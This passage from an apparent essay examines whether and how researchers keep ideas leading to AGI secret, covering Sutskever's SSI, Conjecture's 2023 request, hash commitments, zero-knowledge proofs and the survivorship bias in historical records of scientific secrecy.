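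The critic's guess about Sutskever's motive is plausible. Sutskever told Patel that there are now more companies than ideas, and that testing an idea need not take enormous computing power. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors. A competitor who heard his idea might be able to test it cheaply. But if the idea really led to AGI, being cheap to test would also make it especially dangerous to release. His refusal fits either motive, though he never gave danger as his reason.

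Sutskever's silence is less informative than the plans of his company, SSI, which show that he intends to use whatever he is withholding. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to its closely guarded research. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI, which had no product or revenue, expected to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year because its research had become "worth scaling".

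The investment is also better evidence than a hint in an interview, because Nvidia saw SSI's research before it invested. But Nvidia makes the computers that SSI will use, which gave it another reason to invest, and it has not said publicly what it saw. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) notes that by 26 November SSI had released no model, paper or demonstration. Rumours of an imminent model release had spread in August and October, but nothing appeared either time.

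#### Conjecture's request

In 2023, staff at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, wrote that AGI might well arrive within five years, and that they could think of no remaining obstacle likely to take more than six months of serious effort to overcome. They invited readers who disagreed to say so in the comments, but asked them not to say what the obstacles were.

One reader objected that asking people not to discuss the obstacles to AGI harms shared reasoning unless a strong argument comes with the request, particularly in a post that also urged people not to trust anyone blindly. The reader was tempted to write about the obstacles anyway but held off, partly for fear of sharing something dangerous. Someone else defended the request, arguing that people have no reason to discuss the obstacles if they are wrong about them and would only bring AGI closer if they are right.

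Against that defence, another commenter pointed out that knowing the obstacles would help people judge how much time is left before AGI. Someone who expected it within four years, and hoped to be wrong, asked to hear about the obstacles privately and promised not to use the information to build anything.

The request also made the comments much less useful as evidence. If readers comply, nobody will name an obstacle, whether there are ten good ones or none. Conjecture could count the people who said obstacles existed, but it could not judge their reasons.

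One commenter, who first worked on AI in 1979, saw current models' limited ability to act as agents as an obstacle to AGI, and at first kept this secret. The commenter revealed it only after someone else published a long post on the same subject. The silence probably delayed nothing, because so many companies were interested in agents.

### How to prove that one already knew

A LessWrong commenter who works with language models thought that one breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI. The commenter refused to describe it, but had written down specific predictions and stored them somewhere safe. Another participant complained that nobody could refute an idea that was "scary and hidden". Keeping the predictions private doesn't solve this, because the commenter could change them later.

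A cryptographic hash would at least prevent that. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make two files that give the same string.

The researcher writes a document *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes

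h = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. The string has to go somewhere that records the date and that the researcher can't edit. Years later the researcher releases *m* and *r*, and anybody can recompute *h* and check that it matches. Without the random number, an outsider could guess what a short document said, hash the guess and compare.

Scientists used a cruder version long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later.

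Anthropic publishes hashes for software flaws that it has found but not yet disclosed. Its public ledger shows only a hash and a date for each flaw until the company has told the software's maintainers. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published, so an outsider who doesn't want to rely on the company's word can date the discovery only from the day of publication.

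An opened commitment proves only that the document existed by a certain date. The author may not have thought of the idea, been the first to have it, or had any good reason to believe it. Someone could seal twenty guesses about how to build AGI, wait until one turned out to be right, and open only that one. The author might also have spent the intervening years using the idea.

A sealed document proves almost nothing until its author opens it. A researcher who meant to keep the foundations of AGI secret permanently would never do so. One who waited until somebody else had published would get credit but have no influence over what happened in the meantime. Credit could still matter, as it did to the fission physicists, and a hash of the paper protects it without requiring the author to show the paper to a committee like Gregory Breit's.

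#### Proving that a secret works

A zero-knowledge proof can show more than a hash, because it lets other people check that something hidden has a certain property without seeing it. In March 2026, Google announced that it had designed more efficient quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, but it did not publish them. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company published a zero-knowledge proof instead, so that others could verify its figures without learning how to carry out the attack.

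A zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The company did this by exploiting flaws in Google's code, not by designing a better circuit. Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific results still stood.

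Outsiders matched and improved on Google's secret circuits in about two months, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). They already knew from Google's announcement what was achievable.

A researcher with a secret route to AGI would find it harder to construct this kind of proof. Google could state exactly what its circuits computed and how many operations they needed, whereas nobody has a precise test for whether a method would lead to AGI. The researcher might be able to prove that a hidden program reached a certain score on a benchmark. But competitors would then know that a better method existed, which may be the most valuable part of the secret.

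### Why history cannot settle how often scientists keep such secrets

Suppose that 100 scientists made dangerous discoveries and tried to keep them secret. Ninety died without telling anyone, and ten let the secret slip. Historians would know about only those ten. They would find the same ten if only ten scientists had ever tried to keep such a secret and all of them had failed. The surviving evidence would therefore be the same whether secrecy worked 90 percent of the time or never.

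Secrets kept for a while can still become public. People know about GCHQ's long silence over public-key encryption because the agency eventually disclosed its work, but a scientist working alone may leave no records for anyone to release.

Historians are also more likely to notice a secret if the idea turned out to be dangerous. Leo Szilard's patent on the chain reaction is famous because physicists later built atomic bombs. If fission had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, he might be remembered, if at all, for worrying about an impossible weapon. Other scientists may have hidden ideas that they wrongly thought were dangerous, and nobody has had much reason to look for those ideas.

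Historically, when many people have looked for a useful discovery, somebody has usually published it eventually. But we can't infer from this how many people found it earlier and kept quiet. If Clifford Cocks had worked out his encryption method at home and told no one, the history of RSA would look complete without him.

The living examples have the same bias. Outsiders can discuss what Yudkowsky and Sutskever are withholding only because both men said they were withholding something. A researcher who behaved as the claim predicts would not have mentioned withholding anything.
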